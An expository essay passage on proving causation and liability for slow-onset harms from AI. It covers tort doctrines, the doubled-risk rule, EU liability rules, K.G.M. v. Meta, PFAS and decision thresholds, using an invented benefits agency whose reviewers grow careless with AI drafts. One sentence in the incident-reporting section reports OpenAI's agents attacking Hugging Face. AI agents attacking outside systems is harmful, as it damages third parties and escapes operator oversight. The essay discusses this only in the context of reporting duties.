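Gary Goldfield, an expert for the claimants in the social media cases, reviewed five years of meta-analyses and then applied the Bradford Hill criteria. These are nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal, including how strong it is, whether it is consistent across studies, whether the exposure came first, and whether more exposure brings more harm. The companies objected that he had grouped all platforms and all mental harms together. Judge Kuhl let him testify but excluded his opinion on what the companies knew or should have known.

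Part of her reasoning is doubtful. Many of the studies found harm regardless of what the young people were viewing, and she took this as a sign that the platforms' design was responsible. But a study that doesn't separate content from design can't show which caused the harm. A study that compared heavy and light users of AI without recording the system's answers would have the same problem.

### The doubled-risk rule

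The Bradford Hill criteria can support a judgement that AI can make reviewers careless, but they don't produce a probability that it caused a particular mistake. In an American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true.

Courts in toxic-exposure cases met this problem when claimants had diseases that also occur without the exposure. Usually no medical test could distinguish the two kinds of case, so judges turned to statistics about groups. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), which concerned a nerve disorder that sometimes followed swine flu vaccination, a federal judge reasoned that if vaccinated people had more than twice the usual risk, the vaccine had caused more than half of their cases. Any one case was then more likely than not due to the vaccine. In formula form,

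probability of causation = 1 − (1 / relative risk)

where the relative risk is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. A relative risk of 2 gives exactly 0.50. In 1995, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning in the *Daubert* litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and rejected expert evidence that did not show a doubled risk of birth defects.

The formula is the same as the one for the attributable fraction, so the claimant at the agency can use the earlier estimates. Reviewers at the early adopters miss 50% of planted errors at the end of year 6.

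| Errors missed without AI (invented) | Relative risk | Attributable fraction | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.60 | She passes |
| 27.5% | 1.8 | 0.45 | She fails |

The case depends on whether reviewers across sixty offices would have kept getting worse without AI, which has little to do with the claimant herself. The rule is also all or nothing. If 100 claimants each lost $10,000 and AI caused 60% of the harm ($600,000), the supplier pays the full $1 million. If AI caused 45% ($450,000), the supplier pays nothing.

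She can strengthen her claim with evidence about her own case. If her reviewer missed 10% of planted errors before the system arrived and misses 50% now, the fraction of that reviewer's misses attributable to the system is 0.80, or somewhat less after allowing for the background decline. A log showing that the reviewer opened her file for only two minutes would also help.

Some courts treat a doubled risk as one piece of evidence among several. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), the New Jersey Supreme Court declined to require a doubled risk in the case of a worker with colon cancer, whose expert relied on a relative risk of 1.55. In *Garner*, the expert estimated that the worker's exposure would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers per million people. That is less than 0.4%, far too few to double the overall risk of cancer, yet the appeal court let the expert tell the jury that diesel exhaust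 was more likely than not a cause.

### Greenland and Robins's objection

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the rule is based on a mistake. The attributable fraction measures extra cases, but an exposure can contribute to a case without increasing the total number of cases.

An exposure can contribute to a disease by making it occur earlier. Suppose 30 of 100 exposed workers develop a cancer by the age of 75, and 20 of them would have developed it by then anyway. The attributable fraction is one-third. But if the exposure gave those 20 people the disease ten years early, it contributed to all 30 cases.

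An exposure can also prevent some harms while it causes others. Of 100 faulty drafts at the invented agency, reviewers miss 50 with AI and would have missed 27.5 without it. The excess is 22.5, which gives the fraction 22.5/50 = 0.45. But if the system's tidy layout helps reviewers catch 10 errors that they would otherwise have missed, only 17.5 of the 50 missed errors would have been missed without AI, and AI caused the other 32.5. The probability of causation is then 32.5/50 = 0.65, so the claimant who failed the test at 0.45 should have passed.

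The discrepancy is even larger if she complains about the decision to use AI at all. With AI, 1.5 errors in 100 drafts get past the reviewers, compared with 2 to 2.75 without it, so the group figures show no excess harm. But if human staff's mistakes would have been unrelated to the AI's, about 97% or 98% of the people the agency now wrongly rejects would have received a correct decision without AI. If staff would have made mistakes on the same difficult appeals, the figure could be zero. The agency could narrow this range by asking staff who haven't seen the AI drafts to decide a sample of those appeals again.

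Greenland and Robins show that causation can still be probable when the attributable fraction is below one-half, but the claimant has to prove that it is. If the estimate is unbiased and applies to people like her, the attributable fraction is the minimum probability that the exposure caused her harm. A claimant who passes the doubled-risk test therefore has a sound case, while one who fails it may only lack evidence of how far her probability exceeds the minimum.

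### Radiation compensation

Legislators can decide that uncertainty should favour the injured person. Hilbert notes that American officials award radiation compensation once they judge the exposure as likely as not to have caused the harm, and that they resolve the remaining uncertainty in the claimant's favour.

The scheme for nuclear weapons workers, which Congress created in 2000, does this with a formula. Officials estimate the worker's radiation dose, then calculate the probability that it caused the cancer, based on the dose, the type of cancer and the time since exposure. Because the dose and the risk are both uncertain, the result is a range of probabilities. The scheme pays if the 99th percentile of that range is at least 50%, so a worker can receive compensation even when the best estimate is well below 50%.

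The same approach would help someone whom the agency wrongly rejected at the end of year 4. At that point, AI accounted for 15 of the 40 points by which reviewers fell short, or 0.38 of the shortfall. But the 15-point estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so its 99th percentile is about 29 points. Using 29 points raises the fraction to about 0.73, and the claimant would be paid.

Using the 99th percentile makes it easier to claim when the measurements are less precise. With sixteen times as many planted errors and the same 15-point estimate, the 99th percentile would fall to 0.46 and the claimant would get nothing. Favoring claimants when measurements are poor may be fair if the government that exposed the workers also kept the dose records. It would be harder to justify against a private supplier that had no control over how many tests its customer ran.

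### Foreseeability

A claimant who sues for negligence must also show that the supplier should have foreseen this type of harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone foresaw the details.

Whether a supplier is negligent can change while a slow-onset harm is building up. Suppose the agency sends the supplier its test results at the end of year 2, when the catch rate has fallen to 70%. Until then, the supplier might plausibly say that nobody knew. From year 3, a court could find it negligent for leaving the drafts unchanged despite the results. This could help a claimant whose appeal fails in year 6, if she can show that a warning or a redesign would have changed the outcome, but not someone whose appeal failed in year 1. The first people to suffer a new kind of harm may therefore go uncompensated, because they were harmed before the supplier can be shown to have known about it.

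Courts usually ask what a supplier should have known as well as what it knew. If they asked only what it knew, the rule would also reward suppliers for not looking for harms.

### Time limits

Under the discovery rule, the time allowed for suing starts when the injured person knows, or reasonably should know, about the injury and its cause. The US Supreme Court took this approach in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), in which a railway worker had breathed silica dust for about thirty years before he learned that he had silicosis. The court reasoned that it would make little sense for him to lose his claim before he knew he was ill.

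Even under the discovery rule, the time limit for suing can start before a plaintiff knows which company to sue. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman whose mother had taken DES suspected wrongdoing by 1978 but couldn't tell which company had made the pills. She sued in 1981, after *Sindell* had made it possible to sue without identifying the manufacturer. The Supreme Court of California held that the time limit had started when she suspected wrongdoing, so she had sued too late.

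A statute of repose sets a final deadline that runs from the defendant's actions, regardless of when the claimant learned of the harm. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), people in North Carolina had learned in 2009 that chemicals from a former electronics plant had contaminated their well water. The company had sold the site in 1987, and the state's limit was ten years from its last act. The US Supreme Court held that federal environmental law, which delays the start of ordinary time limits, did not override the state's statute of repose.

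| Rule | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, personal injury | The injured person suspects, or should suspect, that wrongdoing caused the injury | 2 years |
| North Carolina statute in *Waldburger* | The defendant's last relevant act | 10 years |
| EU directive, limitation period | The injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable | 3 years |
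| EU directive, final deadline | The company places the product on the market | 10 years, or 25 for latent personal injury |

If the claimant at the agency learns only in year 12 that an AI system drafted her rejection, the discovery rule may preserve her claim, but a ten-year statute of repose that runs from the sale in year 1 would already have ended it. Legislators adopt such statutes to limit how long companies and insurers remain liable, and because old evidence is unreliable. Both are real concerns, but a ten-year statute bars every claim for a harm that takes fifteen years to appear.

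### The new EU directive

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, so the AI systems people are using now mostly fall under the older, less certain rules.

Claimants don't have to prove negligence. They have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it must presume some of these elements in certain cases:

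- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- It presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

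The company can rebut all of these. The last one matters most for slow-onset harms, but the directive doesn't define "likely" as a specific probability. If national judges read it as more than 50%, it doesn't help a claimant with a fraction of 0.45, though it helps her a good deal if they accept a lower figure because the proof is so difficult.

The 25-year deadline is also narrow, because it applies only when a personal injury was slow to appear. Suppose a company puts a system on the market in January 2027 and a user's illness first shows in 2040. The ten-year limit would have expired in January 2037, but the longer one runs until January 2052. The user must still sue within three years of learning the facts. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Developers update AI systems often, so parties will probably argue about which updates were substantial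 and which version caused the harm.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and their laws may differ. By default, a company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was on the market and under the company's control. This defence could defeat many claims about harms that take years to recognise. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the old directive, and the new one lets states keep such exceptions.

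A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. It would also have covered organisations that use AI, such as the agency. Tran notes that the directive was never adopted, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

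### K.G.M. v. Meta

The closest tested case of gradual harm from a digital product involves a young Californian identified in court as K.G.M. She said that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The plaintiff's lawyers therefore argued that she was harmed by design features, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, that kept her using the platforms compulsively. Meta replied that these features had only led her to content. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Judge Kuhl let the claim go to trial because a company can be liable for a feature that harms users, even if the harm would not have happened without the content.

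Kara Bagot, one of the experts who gave evidence on general causation, concluded that features such as infinite scroll, unpredictable rewards and appearance-altering filters could increase the risk of anxiety, eating disorders and compulsive use. K.G.M. testified that autoplay had contributed to her addiction and that TikTok's endless scrolling had interfered with her sleep.

Snap blamed the many other causes documented in K.G.M.'s records, and ByteDance argued that her problems had begun before she used TikTok. Judge Kuhl left both points to the jury, because later use could have made an existing problem worse. For the claims against Snap, Kuhl found it enough that K.G.M. had used Snapchat and that an expert thought its features could cause such harms. Kuhl did not require evidence that any feature had doubled K.G.M.'s risk.

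Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, the jury found against the other two defendants. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, the jurors decided that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, knew or should have known of the danger to minors, and failed to warn them adequately. They also found that the negligence and the failure to warn were each "a substantial factor" in harming the plaintiff. Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause.

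KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages. The 70% is Meta's share of the compensation, not an estimate of how much of the plaintiff's illness Instagram caused, and the verdict contains no such estimate. Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation* quotes Meta's response that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. That is a fair criticism of any claim that Instagram was the whole cause, but the jury didn't have to decide whether it was.

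The verdict is not final. Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026), and both companies filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Press coverage in early November mentioned no decision. No second jury has tested the theory in the Los Angeles cases. The next claimants chosen for trial settled or, in one case, dropped the remaining claims against Meta (The Straits Times, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026).

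K.G.M. shows that a jury can accept a claim of gradual harm with several causes. But the plaintiff had used the products, could name their features, and could describe how they had harmed her. The claimant at the agency never used the AI system and may not know that it exists.

### Hilbert's layers of intent

Hilbert bases his account of liability (*PNAS*, 30 October 2026) on four American cases, including K.G.M. He argues that courts are using different legal doctrines to reach the same conclusion, that responsibility follows the human decisions that shaped a system. He sorts these decisions into five layers, which apply to the invented agency as follows.

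| Layer | Decision | Example from the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the system should optimise | The developer rewards a confident tone |
| 1 | Training and alignment | The developer picks the past decisions the system learns from |
| 2 | Deployment | The director installs it for appeals, and managers halve review times |
| 3 | Use | Officials decide what to enter and which drafts to approve |
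| 4 | Care after deployment | The agency decides whether to act on falling catch rates |

At each layer, a court would ask whether the party made the decision, whether the decision caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The die's maker is responsible for the odds because it set them, even though it didn't choose the number that came up.

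He thinks existing law is enough for most cases and identifies four gaps:

1. When several companies build one system, it is hard to prove each one's contribution.
2. Claimants can't see inside a model to prove which design choice was at fault. Hilbert suggests presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, which would leave the company to show that it took adequate care. The EU directive's presumptions have a similar purpose.
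3. Product liability looks for a defect at the time of sale, but AI systems change afterwards. He wants clearer duties to monitor them, and more liability for anyone who strips out a developer's safeguards.
4. Lawsuits take years. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is about 630,000 people. Many of them may have been ill already, but courts could not hear even a small fraction of such cases. He proposes a specialised regulator that could require approval before the riskiest systems go on sale.

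Causation is usually the hard part of proving a slow-onset harm, and the framework offers little help with it. Hilbert says that courts assess how much a decision raised the risk of a foreseeable harm, then divide responsibility by a rule. Someone still has to estimate that increase in risk, which is difficult because it requires a baseline and comparison groups.

Hilbert also makes the case law sound more settled than it is. He says the court in *Mobley v. Workday* held a company liable for AI screening of job applicants, but the 2024 ruling only allowed the claim to proceed. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media and AI, and he thanks the founder of the law centre that represents K.G.M. These ties don't make his argument wrong, but they mean he isn't a neutral observer of these cases.

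### When the harm is to a whole society

None of this is much help to someone who claims that AI has reduced people's influence over their government. She has no injury that a doctor can diagnose and no lost property. Her complaint is also the same as everyone else's, and US federal courts reject such general grievances. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required a concrete injury that affects the claimant in particular.

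Institutions that suffer indirectly have had mixed results. Four school districts sued the social media companies in California over the effects on their pupils. Kuhl dismissed their claims in 2024, partly because the districts don't themselves become addicted, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. An appeal court agreed in November 2026, according to Curley's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (2026). But a federal judge let a Kentucky district's case go ahead in an *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and that district later settled with all the companies, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). An electorate that has lost influence would find harm harder to prove, because it has no expense comparable to a school district's spending on counsellors.

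Public law is more promising because officials can sue on behalf of everyone, often without a claimant who has suffered a personal loss. In August 2026, Meta agreed to change its products and to pay American states and territories up to about $18 billion, $5 billion of it conditional on similar settlements with its rivals. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026) lists changes including a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and restrictions at night. Unlike damages for one person, an order to redesign a product can stop a slow harm from growing.

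Legislators can ban a feature without proving that it harmed any particular user. From January 2027, a California law will bar platforms from offering autoplay and personalised feeds to children under 16, unless a court blocks it. Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November, arguing that the law violates free speech and Section 230.

People can also challenge how a government body reaches its decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people a hearing before it cuts off their welfare. A claimant at the agency could argue that a reviewer who approves an AI draft in two minutes hasn't given her a hearing. She would not need an attributable fraction, because her complaint would be that nobody properly considered her case, whether or not the result was right. In 2020, a Dutch court struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a government system that flagged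 people for possible welfare fraud, after civil society organisations sued. The court found that the system violated the right to private life, and the organisations did not have to prove that anyone had lost money.

A climate case suggests how courts might hear claims about slow harm to a whole population. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaints of four older Swiss women because climate change had not affected them severely enough as individuals. But it heard their association's complaint and ruled that Switzerland's climate policy was inadequate. A court could also hear an association of voters or benefit claimants, but the association would need to rely on an existing right. Human rights law protects free elections and private life, but contains no general right to influence how society develops.

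These remedies also depend on public institutions that still respond to people. An attorney general has to want to sue, legislators have to want to pass a law, and a government has to obey the court. If the gradual disempowerment argument is right, these institutions would become less responsive as the harm grew, so public-law remedies are likely to work best early, when there is the least evidence of harm.

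## Keeping evidence and acting before the cause is settled

Acting early on a slow-onset harm means acting on limited evidence. Good records add to that evidence, and a decision rule agreed in advance sets how much is enough. The invented agency could arrange both before it installs its AI system. By the end of year 6, it has no comparison offices left and few people who remember how the work used to be done.

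### Records that nobody can recreate later

| Record to start early | Question it answers | Why later work can't replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rates from before adoption | Has anything changed, and how much does the score normally vary? | Nobody can test reviewers as they used to be |
| Staggered adoption in random order, with dates | Did the AI system cause the change? | The comparison disappears once every office has the system |
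| Hold-out offices that keep working without AI | Is the effect still growing after everyone else adopts? | An office that gives up the system keeps some of its effects |
| Regular planted-error tests | Can people still catch mistakes? | Real errors that nobody caught often leave no trace |
| Model versions and checkpoints | When did a trait appear? | Developers delete old versions |
| Reasons for training decisions | What did the developer know, and what else could it have done? | Staff leave, and hindsight changes what they remember |
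| Exposure histories | Who used which version, for what and for how long? | People recall their past use badly |

If the agency can afford only two of these, it should measure catch rates before adoption and randomize the order in which offices adopt the system. Both are cheap but must be done before the rollout starts. Few agencies can install a system in 100 offices on the same day, so some offices will have to wait anyway, and randomizing the order doesn't make the average wait longer.

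A developer can record the reasons for a training decision in a paragraph. It might write that it rewarded confident wording because officials preferred it in trials, and that it did not test whether that wording led reviewers to catch fewer errors. An investigator could use that note to choose which version to retrain, and a court could use it to judge what the developer should have known. An exposure history could be a single line in each claimant's file, giving the system's version and the minutes the reviewer spent. Without that line, the claimant who sued the supplier might never have learned that AI drafted her rejection.

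### Cost, privacy and withholding a useful tool

Planted-error tests need staff time. If each planted error takes half an hour to prepare, track and remove, 200 errors a quarter would take 400 hours a year, or about a quarter of one full-time job. Storing an old model is cheap, but someone also has to keep the software that runs it.

The records also create legal exposure for developers, because a note about an untested risk is useful to people who sue them. Some developers will therefore prefer to write nothing down. Legislators can weaken that incentive by making missing records count against the company, much as the EU's new product liability rules do when a company fails to disclose evidence.

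Managers could use individual test scores to discipline reviewers, who would then have a reason to find out which errors are planted. The agency could store the scores under codes and give the key to someone outside management. To better protect claimants' privacy, it could keep a sealed random sample of appeals instead of every file, though the smaller record may leave out the variable that later turns out to matter.

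Hold-out offices are harder to justify, because the AI system may help claimants. In the invented case, AI prevents 0.5 to 1.25 errors in every 100 appeals by the end of year 6. If ten hold-out offices decide a total of 10,000 appeals a year, their claimants would face 50 to 125 more errors a year than they would with AI. The agency would be exposing them to those errors without their consent.

A small hold-out group can still be fair if the agency chooses it by lottery, publishes the reason and sets an end date. The agency should also agree in advance to stop early if the difference between the groups becomes large. Rotating the burden between offices looks fairer but spoils the comparison, because reviewers keep habits they formed with AI when they work without it.

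### What current rules require

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California has since added its own reporting requirement in SB 53.

*Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link to their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where relevant, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, and two days for some of the most serious kinds. The European Union defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,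 a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" could cover a system that makes its reviewers careless. A provider doesn't need proof before it reports, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the first report may be incomplete. But the firm also explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a breach of rights counts only if the interference is significant and on a large scale. One wrongly rejected appeal would not qualify, and although thousands might, someone would have to add them up first. The 15-day reporting period begins only when someone becomes aware of an incident.

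Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence. They want it to cover cumulative harm and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers file reports. Several of their examples are fast, such as the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. Their example of German fuel pricing is closer to a slow-onset harm, because prices rose as algorithms reacted to one another without explicit agreement. Reports from outsiders would help with such cases only if the form lets them describe a pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that users should be able to report a sequence of exchanges without having to identify one offending sentence.

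The European Commission planned to apply Article 73 from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). A voluntary code also asks them to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That could preserve some of the records in the table, though the duty is still tied to incidents. Even dramatic events may fall outside the duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that similar incidents in future may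 not be reportable.

The AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale comes closest to catching slow change. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* reports that the Spanish regulator interprets this duty as tracking indicators, setting automatic alerts and regularly testing the system's accuracy. Detecting slow harm requires repeated measurement, but these tests measure only the system, so they would miss the falling catch rate of the invented agency's reviewers. The provider could fix this by adding that rate to its indicators.

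Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers study systemic risks, such as damage to elections or mental health, by requesting data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They don't have to point to an incident first. However, the law does not cover every chatbot, and it would not cover an AI system inside a benefits agency. Researchers can also get only the data that a company still has. None of these rules requires an institution to test its staff before it adopts AI, so the baseline would still be missing even if everyone complied.

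### How evidence about PFAS stayed private

PFAS are synthetic chemicals used in products such as raincoats and food packaging, known as "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*. They later found signs of links to birth defects and prostate cancer. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. By then, PFAS had reached water supplies and people's blood.

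American law made the delay worse. Boyd (2024), in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, explains that when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it presumed the more than 60,000 chemicals already on the market were safe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before regulating it. For new chemicals, companies only had to submit the test results they already had, so a company that had not looked for harm had little to submit. The EPA could demand more tests only if it found an unreasonable risk. Congress amended the law in 2016, but the EPA did not publish its plan for PFAS until 2021 or set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water until 2024, more than sixty years after the rat studies.

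AI developers, like DuPont, hold much of the evidence themselves. They have the checkpoints, the training records and most of the data on use. Asking DuPont to keep records would not have helped with PFAS, because it already had them. An outside body needs to hold copies of the developers' records, or at least have the right to inspect them.

The comparison with PFAS is limited because, as the essay on forever chemicals acknowledges, developers keep changing their models, and a small change can make a model safer or more dangerous. People also remember PFAS because the harm was real, but early evidence can be wrong. In 1977, American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban, and in 2000 government scientists removed saccharin from their list of suspected carcinogens. A rule for acting on early evidence has to allow for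 such errors.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

By the early 1980s, American agencies were producing very different estimates of the same chemical's risk from the same studies. In 1983, the National Research Council tried to restore order with a report known as the Red Book. It separated risk assessment, which establishes what harm an exposure does, from risk management, which means choosing what to do about it in the light of costs, engineering and politics. Assessment has four steps:

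1. Hazard identification: can the exposure cause this harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the harm change with the amount of exposure?
3. Exposure assessment: how much exposure do people actually have?
4. Risk characterization: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is it?

The separation is meant to stop officials from adjusting an estimate to suit a policy, or from presenting a political choice as a scientific result. At the invented agency, the analysts would estimate how much of the decline is due to AI, and the director would decide whether to withdraw the system. The expense of withdrawal should not lead the analysts to report a smaller effect.

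Value judgments enter the assessment through its assumptions. For example, scientists can't directly measure the cancer risk from a very small dose of radiation, but they can assume that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose or that it vanishes below some threshold. In 2025, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider the assumption of proportional risk and adopt fixed limits. The essay on forever chemicals objects that he had no new evidence, and that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions. The agency's analysts face a similar choice when they pick a baseline. That choice can change the attributable fraction from 0.60 to 0.45, so they should publish both figures.

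The consumer advocate Ralph Nader rejected the whole approach as "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" (quoted in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*). He warned that ever finer quantification could become a permanent reason to delay action on harms people could already see.

The history of benzene supports him. In 1977, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, proposed to cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. In 1980, the Supreme Court rejected the limit because OSHA had not shown that the risk was significant. OSHA spent most of the next decade on further studies and calculations. It set the same limit in 1987, and industry did not contest it. Boyd cites an estimate that the delay will have caused 275 deaths from two kinds of cancer, though another review put the leukaemia deaths alone at anywhere from 30 to more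 than 1,000.

Boyd also shows that industry groups lobbied for the study that became the Red Book, and that they had wanted for years to separate risk assessment from risk management. He concludes that formal risk assessment has mainly served to restrain regulators. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA when it adopted the framework, answered this kind of criticism by arguing that regulators need some estimate of risk to decide which of tens of thousands of substances to address first. Without one, he said, they would have to restrict anything that showed any sign of harm.

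Ruckelshaus is right that someone has to rank the risks, but action can begin before the ranking is precise. OSHA had wanted to act automatically once good evidence showed that a substance caused cancer, without a lengthy calculation for each one. The invented agency's managers could similarly restore full-length reviews whenever the catch rate falls below 70% two quarters in a row, while the analysts look for the cause. With 200 planted errors a quarter and a true catch rate of 80%, a score under 70% would be more than three standard deviations below the true rate, so chance alone would almost never trigger the change.

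### Whether to wait for proof

Suppose that by the end of year 2, both groups of offices have steadily become worse at catching planted errors. The early adopters now catch 70% of them and the others 77.5%. The estimated effect of AI is a loss of 7.5 points, but each score is based on 200 planted errors, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 19, and the result is not statistically significant.

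Withdrawing the system now would cost $2 million. If AI is eroding the reviewers' skills and the agency waits four years for proof, waiting will cost $15 million after subtracting the system's benefits over that time. Most of this is for retraining and for the errors that reviewers let through after a bad update. If AI is not the cause, waiting costs nothing.

If p is the probability that AI is the cause, waiting costs 15p million on average and acting costs 2 million. Acting is cheaper when p is greater than 2/15, or about 13%.

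This leaves out what the agency loses if it withdraws a harmless and useful system. Call that loss b, the cost of withdrawal c and the cost of waiting h. Acting then costs c + (1 − p)b on average and waiting costs ph, so acting is cheaper when

p > (c + b) / (h + b)

| Change to the invented figures (in $ millions) | Calculation | Act now if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/15 | 13% |
| Withdrawal costs 5 | 5/15 | 33% |
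| Waiting costs only 6 | 2/6 | 33% |
| Waiting costs 40 | 2/40 | 5% |
| Withdrawal prevents only half the harm | 2/7.5 | 27% |
| A mistaken withdrawal loses 5 in benefits | 7/20 | 35% |
| A mistaken withdrawal loses 20 in benefits | 22/35 | 63% |

The evidence at the end of year 2 can justify acting even though it is not proof. If the agency had no view beforehand and the parallel-trends assumption holds, there is about a 74% chance that the true effect is at least half the estimate. If an effect of half the size would cost half as much, the threshold for withdrawing the system is a probability of 2/7.5, or 27%. The agency should then withdraw it even if it halves the 74% to 37% to allow for confounders. But if a mistaken withdrawal would also lose $5 million in benefits, the threshold is 56%, and the decision depends on how much the agency lowers the 74% for confounders.

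The agency may also have better options than withdrawing or waiting. Suppose a one-year trial costs $0.5 million and would show whether AI is the cause. Suppose also that, of the $15 million cost of waiting, $13 million builds up evenly over the four years and $2 million pays for the eventual withdrawal. If AI is the cause, running the trial and then withdrawing costs 0.5 + 3.25 + 2 = $5.75 million. With no benefits at stake, the trial is the cheapest choice when p is between about 5% and 29%. However, a slow effect might not show up within a year, so the agency could still be waiting after the trial.

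Li and colleagues suggest testing reversible safeguards while gathering stronger evidence. For example, the agency could restore full-length reviews in half of its offices, chosen at random. Claimants there would get some protection at once, and comparing those offices with the rest would show how much the short reviews matter.

These calculations also assume that the decision-maker counts every cost. The agency would pay the $2 million from its own budget, while claimants would bear much of the $15 million. A director who considers only the agency's budget will therefore wait too long, which is a reason to let someone else set the threshold.

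### Testing whether the agency can still go back

The calculation treats the cost of withdrawal as fixed, but that cost may rise while the agency waits. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Doing so, they say, requires maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux said he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

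The most direct test is to switch the system off for a while. The agency could pick a few offices at random each year, without notice, and have them work without AI for two months. It would check four things:

- Expertise: how many appeals can staff decide in a week, and how many planted errors do they catch?
- Knowledge: can they find the rules, templates and past decisions they need?
- Deliberation: can the committee draw up its own list of options and choose between them?
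- Authority: can the director order the switch-off under the contract, and get the agency's data back from the supplier?

Someone who looked only at the catch rate could miss problems that the other results show. Suppose each office decided 100 appeals a week before AI. In switch-off tests, offices manage 85 a week at the end of year 2, 65 at the end of year 4 and 40 at the end of year 6. Reviewers might still catch errors well in year 6, but without AI they wouldn't have time to write all the decisions, and each office's backlog would grow by 60 appeals a week.

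A two-month test is better than a one-day test because some of the loss may be temporary, as the Norwegian colonoscopy study suggests. But a test in only a few offices could still understate the loss, because they can borrow experienced staff from their neighbours, which they couldn't do if every office lost the system at once. The agency should forbid such help during the test or switch the system off across a whole region. It should also be ready to stop a test that leaves claimants without income.

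If the tests show that the cost of withdrawing the system has risen from $2 million to $8 million, and the other original figures are unchanged, the threshold for acting rises from 13% to 53%. The system's effect on staff would then be a reason to keep it. If the agency thinks there is a 40% chance that it will one day have to withdraw the system, keeping the cost at $2 million saves an average of 0.4 × $6 million = $2.4 million. The agency could justify spending up to that much on switch-off tests and practice without AI, even before anyone knows whether AI caused the decline.
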